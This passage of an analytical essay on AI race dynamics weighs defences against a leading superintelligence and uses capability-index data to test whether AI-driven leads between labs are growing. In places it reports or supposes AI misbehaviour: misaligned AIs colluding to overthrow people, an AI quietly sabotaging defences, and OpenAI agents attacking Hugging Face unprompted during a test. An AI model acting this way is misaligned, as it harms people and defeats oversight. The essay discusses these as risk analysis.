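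Buterin considers defences against the engineered diseases that kill most people in the race ending. Cleaner air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and a simple boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together they would cut it by a factor of 18, just about enough to stop measles, in which one patient can infect up to 18 others. These factors are guesses, but Buterin's argument doesn't require a perfect defence, because an AI that already holds a powerful position might not risk an attack that could partly fail.

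On computer security, he concedes that an attacker with the only superhuman bug finder would find many bugs, but once defenders have similar tools, developers can find the bugs before releasing the software. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is an early example. As for persuasion, people could have their own AI that is only slightly weaker than the one trying to manipulate them.

All this assumes that others have good AI. Buterin acknowledges this, and writes that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else. He concludes that spreading the technology is safer than helping a well-meaning laboratory win.

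Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed about how large a lead defenders could withstand. In the comments under *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), Kokotajlo wrote that a six-month lead was probably too big during a fast takeoff, because the stronger AI might think of a strategy that the defenders had missed or sabotage their countermeasures. At AI 2027's multiplier of 250, six months is worth 125 years of normal progress. He would have been more optimistic if several American companies were within three months of the leader. Davidson replied that physical infrastructure takes years to roll out, so a defender six months behind seemed fine. Davidson has the better case for attacks that need factories, because six months is short compared with the conversion time, but a six-month lead could be far too long if the attack came through computer networks.

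Others in the discussion doubted that the defenders' AI would be on their side. If every advanced AI has goals its makers did not intend, the AIs might agree to overthrow people and divide the gains. An AI in charge of developing defences could also quietly neglect the ones that would work. Eliezer Yudkowsky added that society rarely builds defences in advance, and asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions that other AIs had encouraged. These objections weaken Buterin's hope of protecting humanity more than his case against a single dominant laboratory, because several AIs that bargain with one another are still several powers.

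### Factories, institutions and sabotage

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to spread through the economy over decades. Companies have to find uses for a new technology, test it, retrain people and reorganise their work, and they move most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Electric motors, for instance, raised factory productivity only about 40 years after the technology became available, once owners had redesigned the buildings and the flow of work. If putting superintelligence to use required similar changes, followers would have many times longer than three months to catch up.

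Alexander's counterexample is Willow Run, the bomber factory that the American government asked Ford to build in the Second World War. Three years after the request, it was producing a bomber every hour. It had almost unlimited money and political support, and it could draw on Ford's existing staff and plants. AI 2027 assumes that superintelligence could do the same sort of thing in one year, which is still four times as long as a three-month lead. Alexander is sceptical that it could move that fast, but he defers to his colleagues' research.

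The AI 2027 team did not expect quick results from factories. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explains why the scenario leaves two years or more between superintelligence and control. Robots first have to build more robots, and the AIs move slowly because they want to be sure they can survive without people. The delay gives the Chinese AI time to become powerful enough to bargain with.

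Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies less to a leader that doesn't need customers. A government can order its army to adopt a system, and a cyberattack requires no cooperation from the victim. The quick ways to turn a capability lead into power therefore involve computers and existing institutions, and people can defend both by changing passwords, disconnecting machines or refusing orders.

Rivals may also try to stop the leader before it gains a decisive advantage. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would sabotage any project that seemed about to give one country control over the rest. They could start with spying and cyberattacks on training runs, and bomb data centres if that failed. They call this stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Alexander also thinks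 that if everyone knew the United States would have superintelligence three months before China, China might consider attacking American data centres, but that the danger could also lead to a deal.

Sabotage requires the follower to know what is happening. Satellites can show a country its rival's data centres, but not how much AI is speeding up the research inside them. METR's experience at Anthropic shows that this speedup is hard to measure even with the company's cooperation. Three months is also very little time to detect a runaway, agree on what it means and decide to risk a war, and a leader could shorten the warning further by keeping its best models internal. The threat of sabotage also works only between states, since a company can't bomb its competitor.

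### Spending the lead on safety

The leader can also use its lead to slow down and make its AI safer, as OpenBrain does in the slowdown ending. In 2026, both leading American companies did some of this.

Many of their reasons came from an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, although nobody had asked them to. In August, OpenAI slowed the development and release of new models over security and alignment concerns, as Maggie Harrison Dupré reported in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (2026). In September, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI later said the pause had come at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

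In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for the whole industry to slow down. He worried that AI was now speeding up its own development, and that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's might be able to take over the internet. Under his plan, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic countries would coordinate limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He thought that even "an extra year or two" of alignment work before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk.

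On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he calls the delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. He proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

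In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated how much time each measure would gain. The figures are medians from the AI Futures Project's model. Those for the waiting periods are conditional on companies applying the rule throughout the takeoff.

| Measure | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
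| 14-day wait | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

A wait recurs with every new model, so the total delay can be longer than a single wait. In Lifland's model, the six-week delay to pretraining would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this slightly understates the delay. His model failed to predict the acceleration of 2026, but its estimates suggest that Anthropic has given up much less than six weeks of its research lead.

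A leader three months ahead would therefore still be ahead after a 14-day wait. A wait of 60 to 90 days could put it behind an American rival that did not follow the same rule, though it would probably still be ahead of China. That is a good reason for Amodei to want a law that binds every American company. OpenAI has the same problem, and complained that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

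The "extra year or two" is harder to get because it is longer than the 6 to 12 months by which Amodei says American models usually lead Chinese ones. The United States could not take that time alone without giving up the lead he wants to keep. Amodei would slow China by restricting chips and strengthening protection against theft. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei says, especially if China would struggle to push the frontier forward by itself. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than any lead, and that only an international agreement could provide that much time. He would pause research at once, try to negotiate, and resume as slowly as possible if China refused.

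His team had run into this difficulty when they wrote the slowdown ending. They tried for a while to write a version in which things went well even though two or three months of caution were not enough to make the AI safe. They could not find one that seemed realistic, because the race left too little time.

The governments were less interested in slowing down. Alberto Romero recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected the September proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that Beijing called it a "Cold War playbook". If both governments believe the winner takes everything, each has a reason to keep racing, even if they are wrong.

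## What the gaps between developers from 2024 to 2026 show

If AI already turns small leads into large ones, the leading models should be pulling away from the rest. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can be used to check this because it scores models from nearly every developer on one scale. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. In theory, a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

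### What each hypothesis predicts

Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, so a follower four months behind is about 5 points behind. If AI then made the leader 1.9 times as fast (METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration), the leader would gain 28.5 points a year. The table shows where the follower would be a year later under four hypotheses. "Months behind" means the time since the leader was at the follower's present level.

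| Hypothesis | Months behind | Points behind | How long a leader stays first | Does the most automated laboratory gain most? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No amplification: AI doesn't change anyone's pace | 4 | 5 | No trend | No |
| Constant time lead: the follower speeds up just as the leader did, four months later | 4 | 9.5 | No trend | Only until the others speed up too |
| Lengthening time lead: only the leader speeds up | 8 | 18.5 | Longer and longer | Yes |
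| Convergence: followers copy or spend their way back | Under 4 | Usually under 5 | Shorter and shorter | No, the followers do |

If both developers speed up to 28.5 points a year and the leader stays four months ahead, the gap is 9.5 points. If only the leader speeds up, it gains 13.5 points on the follower over the year, which widens the original 5-point gap to 18.5. At its old pace, the follower would then need about 15 months to reach the leader's level at the end of that year.

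### Who has been first

GPT-4 led the index for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Between then and June 2026 the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median model kept it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. OpenAI's o1 led for just over three months, the longest of any model after GPT-4.

That count includes changes within a single company. On the scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026, only nine of the 17 changes moved the lead to a different company. In the other eight, a new OpenAI model replaced an older one. OpenAI led for about 80 per cent of the period.

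OpenAI's three longest leads lasted 6.6, 7.1 and 5.9 months, so they didn't lengthen as its AI improved. Google ended the first two, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, but then led for only 16 and 23 days. Anthropic ended the third in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5. ProPakistani reports that this was Anthropic's first time in the lead since Claude 3.5 Sonnet two years earlier, and that the margin was one point.

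Margins like that are too small to mean much. Four of the 17 new leaders beat the old one by less than a point, while the 90 per cent intervals around most of these scores are three to seven points wide. First place on the index also doesn't guarantee that customers can use the model. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* recounts that three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government made Anthropic withdraw it temporarily because its safeguards could be bypassed.

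By September, OpenAI had reached 167 and Anthropic 165. In November, Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, and enthusiastic reports appeared about Google's Gemini Neon. Mowshowitz quotes one user who said that Neon had solved problems that no other model, including Fable 5.2, could solve. Another user preferred Neon for analysing experiments but called Astra "the runaway winner" at writing. These are only impressions, but no company was obviously far ahead of the other two.

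Globaia, a website that charts the index, counts 12 times since March 2023 that the record passed from one laboratory to another. If it counts the same way, three of those came after Fable 5's release in June. A leader whose advantage was compounding should have become harder to overtake.

### How far behind the others are

The gap between developers is a better test than the number of changes at the top, which depends partly on how often companies release models. The table compares each developer's best model on 15 August 2025 and 15 August 2026, using Epoch AI's September scores for both years. Months behind are rounded and counted from the day any model first matched or beat the developer's score.

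| Developer | Points behind, 2025 | Months behind, 2025 | Points behind, 2026 | Months behind, 2026 | Points gained over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 2 | 11.7 |
| Anthropic | 5.6 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 18.0 |
| Google | 4.2 | 4 | 5.4 | 5 | 11.3 |
| xAI | 3.1 | 4 | 6.3 | 6 | 9.2 |
| Alibaba | 5.2 | 4 | 6.1 | 5 | 11.7 |
| Moonshot | 9.4 | 8 | 5.2 | 5 | 16.8 |
| DeepSeek | 8.0 | 8 | 7.3 | 6 | 13.2 |
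| Meta | 17.0 | 11 | 7.3 | 6 | 22.1 |

Google, xAI and Alibaba lost ground, while Moonshot, DeepSeek and Meta gained it. The five other than Meta trailed by an average of 6.0 points, and by a little under six months, in both 2025 and 2026. But the spread among all six narrowed, from between 3 and 17 points behind in 2025 to between 5 and 7 in 2026.

The leader's margin over its nearest rival hasn't trended upward either. It was 7.5 points when o1 came out in December 2024, 3.1 with GPT-5, 2.0 with GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025, 5.8 with GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, and 0.8 with Fable 5. In September OpenAI led by 2 points. The largest margin came from the invention of reasoning models, when AI did little of the research. DeepSeek's R1 cut that margin to 3 points within five weeks.

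Meta had the largest recovery. Its Llama 4 Maverick scored 133 in April 2025, nearly 12 points behind the best model. A year later, its Muse Spark scored 152.6 and was 6 points behind, even though the best score had risen by 14. This followed what Epoch AI calls a "big hiring spree", so money and people may explain the recovery without any advantage in research AI. Meta looks even closer on Artificial Analysis's index. In September, Muse Spark 1.3 scored 48 on it, one point above GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July. The leaders, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, tied at 53.

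Comparisons by country and by type of release give similar lags. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, reached a level that OpenAI had passed a little over four months earlier.

The head of the Chinese company Zhipu AI has said the gap between the two countries may actually be widening, and his company's own models provide some evidence for this. GLM-4.6 was 8.7 points behind the best model when it came out in September 2025, and GLM-5.2 was 10.5 points behind in June 2026. But GLM-5.1, released between the two, was only 7.7 points behind.

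Open-weight models have fallen slightly further behind the best closed models. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, estimate that the lag has averaged four months since January, up from three in their previous estimate in October 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks.

### An 8-point gap that looks like acceleration

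Edwards and Emberson also report an average gap of 8 points. At 15 points a year, developers would gain only 5 points in four months. Taken at face value, 8 points in four months is a pace of 24 points a year, which would suggest that the leaders had sped up a lot.

Most of the discrepancy probably arises because progress happens in jumps. Kimi K2.6, an open model, scored 151.0 in April 2026, when the best closed score was 158.6. Closed models had first passed Kimi's score in November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro raised their best from 150.3 to 153.1. Kimi was therefore five months and 7.6 points behind, even though the best score rose by only 5.5 points in those five months. The other 2.1 points are the amount by which Gemini 3 Pro had exceeded Kimi's score.

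The gap in points also changes quickly. Three days after Kimi K2.6 appeared, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro and the gap grew to 10.7 points. A measurement taken that week would have fitted the prediction of 9.5 well. In July, the release of Kimi K3 cut the gap to 5.2, almost the same as the best open model's gap in August 2025.

### Mythos Preview and the companies that matched it

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is the best candidate for a leader suddenly pulling away. On Anthropic's version of the index, it represented about six months of progress in two months. But Todd reports that when outsiders converted its score to Epoch's scale, they got about 161, close to the existing trend. He had heard that even this was slightly too high, because Anthropic had set the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130.

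If Mythos Preview's score of 161 is right, OpenAI matched it 16 days later with GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.7. The real delay could have been longer or shorter, since both companies used their models internally before announcing them. A score of 161 would also mean that OpenAI's 5.8-point lead over Anthropic in April was overstated, because Epoch's data don't include Mythos Preview.

Other tests suggest a longer lead. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, Mythos Preview scored 64.7 per cent with tools. AI Stats lists GPT-5.5 Pro at 57.2 per cent and Meta's best at 58.4 per cent that month, though the developers reported all these scores themselves. In July, OpenAI listed benchmarks on which GPT-5.6 Sol beat Fable, including an index of coding agents, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure*. Fable 5 belongs to the same class of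 model as Mythos Preview, so OpenAI took about three months to catch up on those tests.

The two versions of the index disagree partly because they measure different things. According to hugobowne's *Epoch AI*, Anthropic built its version mostly from internal benchmarks that overlap little with Epoch's public data, so the scores are not directly comparable. Todd guesses that Anthropic's version contains more coding and agent tasks, while Epoch's depends more on mathematics at the high end. He gives more weight to Anthropic's because coding agents matter more for speeding up research. If he is right, a leader could pull away in the skills that matter for a runaway while its overall score stayed close to its rivals'.

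Some of Anthropic's jump was also catching up. Its Opus 4.5 had scored below 10 per cent on the hardest problems of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 88 per cent and GPT-5.5 about 75. A company that fixes a weakness can improve very quickly for a while without changing its long-run pace.

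### Whether the most automated laboratory gained most

Anthropic, which has published the strongest evidence of AI speeding up its research, gained 18 points in the year to August 2026, while OpenAI gained under 12. One would expect this difference from amplification, but Meta gained 22 points and Moonshot nearly 17, and nobody has shown that either company gets more help from its AI than OpenAI does. Companies that start behind can also gain by copying, and Anthropic started 5.6 points behind.

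Measuring in August also favors Anthropic, because OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra soon after. From early October 2025 to September 2026, Anthropic rose about 18 points, from 146.9 to 165, and OpenAI rose about 17, from 150.3 to 167. If Anthropic had been working at 1.9 times the old pace of 15 points a year and OpenAI at 1.1 times, they would have gained about 26 and 15 points respectively.

A difference of one point instead of eleven is hard to reconcile with a large advantage for Anthropic, at least in the abilities Epoch's index measures. It doesn't refute METR's estimate, which used Anthropic's version of the index and included models Anthropic had not released. But an advantage that exists only in unreleased models, or only on Anthropic's own tests, has not yet changed the companies' public ranking.

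### How large a change the index could detect

If the time lead stays at four months, the predicted gap widens from 5 points to 9.5. The 90 per cent interval is about 3 points either side of Fable 5's score and 2.5 either side of Kimi K3's. If the errors are independent, the gap between the two models is uncertain by about 4 points in each direction (the square root of 3² + 2.5²). The change between two such gaps is uncertain by 5 to 6 points, so a single pair of comparisons can't reliably show a widening of 4.5.

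Averaging over several followers helps, but any error in the leader's score affects every gap. The test is even weaker for close rivals, because a company two months behind would go from 2.5 points behind to 4.75, a change well within the noise.

Revisions to the index can also widen a gap by about the predicted amount when the models haven't changed. Epoch AI recalculates all the scores together whenever it adds new results. In the data behind its May comparison of open and closed models, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 and Muse Spark scored 155.1. By September their scores were 161.7 and 152.6, so the gap had grown from about 4 points to about 9. Anyone who took the earlier gap from the May edition and the later gap from the September edition would have found almost exactly the predicted widening.

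The constant-lead hypothesis also predicts a wider gap only if the best models improve faster, and on Epoch AI's index they had not done so by the end of August. Epoch AI fits a straight line rising 14 points a year to every record since September 2024. The stable gap of 6 points between the leader and five of its followers therefore doesn't count against the hypothesis.

A lengthening lead would be much easier to see. If only the leader sped up, the gap would grow by 13.5 points in a year, more than twice the uncertainty. The largest increase in the table is xAI's, at 3.2 points. But if the leader worked at 1.9 times the old pace and the follower at 1.5 times, the gap would grow by 6 points a year, and ordinary variation could hide much of that.

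AI progress accelerated in 2024, at roughly the time reasoning models arrived, according to Epoch AI. A four-month lag meant a gap of less than 3 points at the old pace of 8 points a year, and 5 points at the new pace. In July 2024, Meta's open Llama 3.1 was one point behind the best model, but since mid-2025 the best open models have usually been 5 to 10 points behind. The gap in points widened because the whole field had found a better way to train models, so even a clear widening in 2027 would not prove that AI was doing the research.

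### What else could hide or imitate a growing lead

The index mostly covers models that companies have released. Suppose the leader waits three months to release each new model and the follower waits one. A public lag of four months then means a real lag of six. If the leader starts waiting longer, the public lag can stay the same or even shrink while the real lag grows.

Differences in computing power can also hide the effect of research AI or be mistaken for it. In April, Epoch AI guessed that Chinese developers' lag had stayed roughly constant because their overall shortage of computing power had too, although the gap in training compute had grown somewhat. Epoch described the effect of research AI at the time as "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", but expected that it could later widen the gap even between companies whose relative computing power stayed the same.

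Followers also keep the lag short by training on a leader's outputs. The real gap may be larger than the measured one, since Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open models tune them more aggressively to benchmarks.

When a test is nearly solved, the best models' scores can differ only slightly. Fable 5 scores 88 per cent on the hardest part of FrontierMath, so a better model can beat it by at most 12 percentage points. Epoch's index avoids a fixed ceiling by adding harder tests, but its estimates for the best models have become less certain. The 90 per cent interval was 2.8 points wide for o1 and 6.4 for Fable 5.

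The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in the second half of 2026 probably slowed both leaders. Followers that kept working would have gained on them even if AI had given the leaders an advantage.

The effect has also had very little time to appear. In spring 2026, Todd estimated that AI had sped up overall AI progress by a factor of about 1.2, based on Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that it had made researchers 1.6 times as productive. At that pace, a four-month lag corresponds to 6 points instead of 5, a difference no existing index could detect. Most of the record from 2024 to 2026 therefore covers a period when even people who believe in amplification would expect almost none.

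### Which hypotheses remain

The record is least consistent with a rapidly growing lead. If the lead were growing that fast, unreleased models, pauses and copying would have to be hiding more than 10 points of added lead in a single year, about as much as OpenAI gained in the year to August. A slowly growing lead is still possible, especially in coding and research skills, where the general index is least informative.

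The gaps don't fit general convergence well either. Meta and Moonshot caught up a great deal, but Google, xAI and Alibaba fell back, and open models went from three months behind to four.

It is too early to fully judge Anthropic's 2023 forecast that nobody would catch the best companies of 2025/26, because that period is only just ending. But Anthropic itself rose from fifth place in August 2025 to first in June 2026, which shows that a developer could still recover from a lag of about five months.

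That leaves two main explanations: either there is no amplification, or the time lead stays constant while the capability gap widens. They predict the same thing until the frontier speeds up, which may have happened recently. Globaia now puts the best score at 174. Epoch's trend implied about 169 for early December, with a range of 165 to 175, so 174 is high but still consistent with the old pace. A rise from OpenAI's 167 in September to 174 would mean a pace of about 28 points a year, very close to 1.9 times the old one.

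Three months is a short period, and the two scores may come from different editions of the index. But if the pace holds, a follower that stays four months behind should be 9 or 10 points behind by early 2027. If the gap stays at 5 or 6 points instead, followers will have cut their lag to little more than two months.
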